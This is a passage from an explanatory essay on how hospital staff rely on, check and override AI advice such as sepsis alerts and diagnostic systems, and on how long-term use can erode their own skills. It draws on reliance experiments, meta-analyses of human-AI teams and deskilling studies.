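| Shown with the logic questions | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

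The language model's explanations improved both kinds of reliance, and they were the only display with which people did better than the AI alone. One possible reason is that a reader can follow a written argument step by step and notice where it fails, while a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the puzzle itself. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this reason directly, and each group had only 20 people. Even the best group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

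Staff can't verify a sepsis alert immediately, since laboratory results may take a day or more, but they can check some of the evidence for it. If the screen shows "new confusion" with a link to the nurse's note, a doctor can see within seconds whether the note describes the patient's condition today or was copied from an earlier stay. The doctor couldn't check this from a bar chart that only showed that confusion added 12 points to the risk.

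The checking time needed to catch each error also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches four out of five errors. If 20 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, staff spend about an hour for each error they catch. An explanation that cuts each check to two minutes reduces this to about 12 minutes. But if a better model is wrong only once in 100 cases, even two-minute checks take more than four hours per error caught. Staff will be tempted to stop checking, and on an ordinary day this will seem to do no harm.

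### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It compared people using AI with people alone and, as a stricter test, with whichever of people or AI did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an October 2026 repeat of the analysis for generative AI, using a largely new set of studies. The figures are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations.

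| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the results would have been better if the stronger of the two had decided alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

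One study in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In another, identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

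The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. The first found no significant effect, while the second found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. Their measures can explain some of this difference, because an explanation that makes people follow a more accurate AI will improve their results over working alone even if they catch fewer of its errors. Both analyses cover very different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the second analysis's finding as exploratory. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the data for the second analysis, with only limited checks by people.

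A hospital should therefore report its test results for staff alone, the alert alone, and staff with the alert. If staff with the alert do worse than the alert alone, the hospital has to ask what the staff's decisions add.

### When the model is better than the doctor

Whether users rely on the advice at the right times is becoming a harder question to avoid. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

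With a gap this large, overriding the system loses many correct diagnoses. Suppose a doctor replaces the system's diagnosis in 20 of 100 very hard cases, choosing the cases no better than at random. About 17 of the replaced diagnoses were correct. If the doctor finds the right diagnosis in 36% of the cases the system got wrong, the doctor corrects only about one of the other three, so accuracy falls from 83% to 68%.

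A doctor who chooses more carefully can do better, but the standard is demanding. Let $w$ be the share of overridden diagnoses that were wrong. If the doctor finds the right diagnosis in 36% of those cases, overriding increases accuracy only when

$$0.36\,w > 1 - w,$$

which means that $w$ must be above 74%. Only 17% of the system's diagnoses are wrong, so the doctor would have to be very good at spotting them. For the emergency cases, with 47% in place of 36%, the share would have to be above 68%.

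Overriding the model is more likely to help when the model and the user are about equally accurate and the answer is yes or no. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model correctly judged whether chest X-rays showed signs of severe lung injury 84.7% of the time, and doctors did so 80.8% of the time. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer always gives the right one, so overriding improves accuracy as long as more than half of the rejected answers are wrong.

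Microsoft's figures come from simulated cases, so they don't show how often the system would be right on a ward or how well doctors would do with its help. They do suggest that some oversight should have a purpose other than producing a better diagnosis. A doctor who can't diagnose more accurately than the system may still notice that it has another patient's blood results, or that the patient belongs to a group on which nobody has tested it. The doctor can ask what the patient wants, which affects the treatment however accurate the diagnosis is. The doctor can also refuse to start a dangerous treatment until another test confirms the diagnosis, which limits the harm from a rare error while still making use of the system's advice.

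Oversight also includes looking for patterns across cases that no single bedside decision would reveal. A senior doctor who reviews a month of overrides and outcomes might find that the system keeps missing one disease, and have it switched off for those patients.

A hospital needs to test directly whether staff recognize when they shouldn't rely on the system's advice. It could swap two patients' laboratory results, include a pregnant patient when the system has been tested only on patients who aren't pregnant, or have the system recommend a drug the patient is allergic to, and count how often staff notice. For an ordinary disagreement about the diagnosis, it could require a second opinion or another test before anyone overrides the system, but a patient with sepsis may not have time to wait for either.

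Another option is to divide the cases between the AI and the person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to their visual puzzles would have been if they had used the AI's answer whenever it was clearly more probable than the alternatives, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves. They calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so the approach still needs to be tested in its own trial.

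If the hospital requires staff to accept the model's answer in some cases, it has automated those decisions and needs evidence that the model is safe without a person to catch its errors. Having a doctor approve every recommendation without being able to judge it does not provide that evidence, and the doctor may take the blame for mistakes that nobody in that position could have caught.

### What happens after months of use

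*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. With repeated use, people may come to accept a model's advice too readily, grow tired of false alerts, or learn when the model is reliable. Their own skill may also change.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these changes. Suppose the table shows the share of septic patients that nurses recognise.

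| | No earlier use of the alert | Six months with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert off today | 70% | 62% |
| Alert on today | 80% | 78% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, from 70% to 80%. The habituation effect is the change caused by getting used to the alert, from 80% to 78%. Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 8 points over never having the alert. The skilling effect compares nurses who have just lost the alert with nurses who never had it, and here it is a loss of 8 points.

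In a common trial design, researchers switch the alert on and off at random for the same nurses. If this exposure were enough to reduce the nurses' skill, a trial on this ward would compare 78% with 62%. The estimated benefit would be 16 points, twice the real one, because using the alert had made the nurses worse at working without it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning some staff to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times.

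There is already some evidence that such losses happen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of randomising doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

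The tool's design can make a difference. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Raees and Papangelis describe 2025 work by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations that anticipated likely misconceptions improved people's own decisions.

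Staff need to be able to recognise sepsis without the alert every day, because they have to find the patients it misses. This skill matters even more when the laboratory link fails or an untested update forces the hospital to switch the alert off. The hospital can test the skill by having staff assess a set of past cases without the alert before installing it, and a similar set every few months afterwards. If they recognise fewer septic patients than before, they need regular practice without the alert, starting with the kinds of patient it tends to miss.
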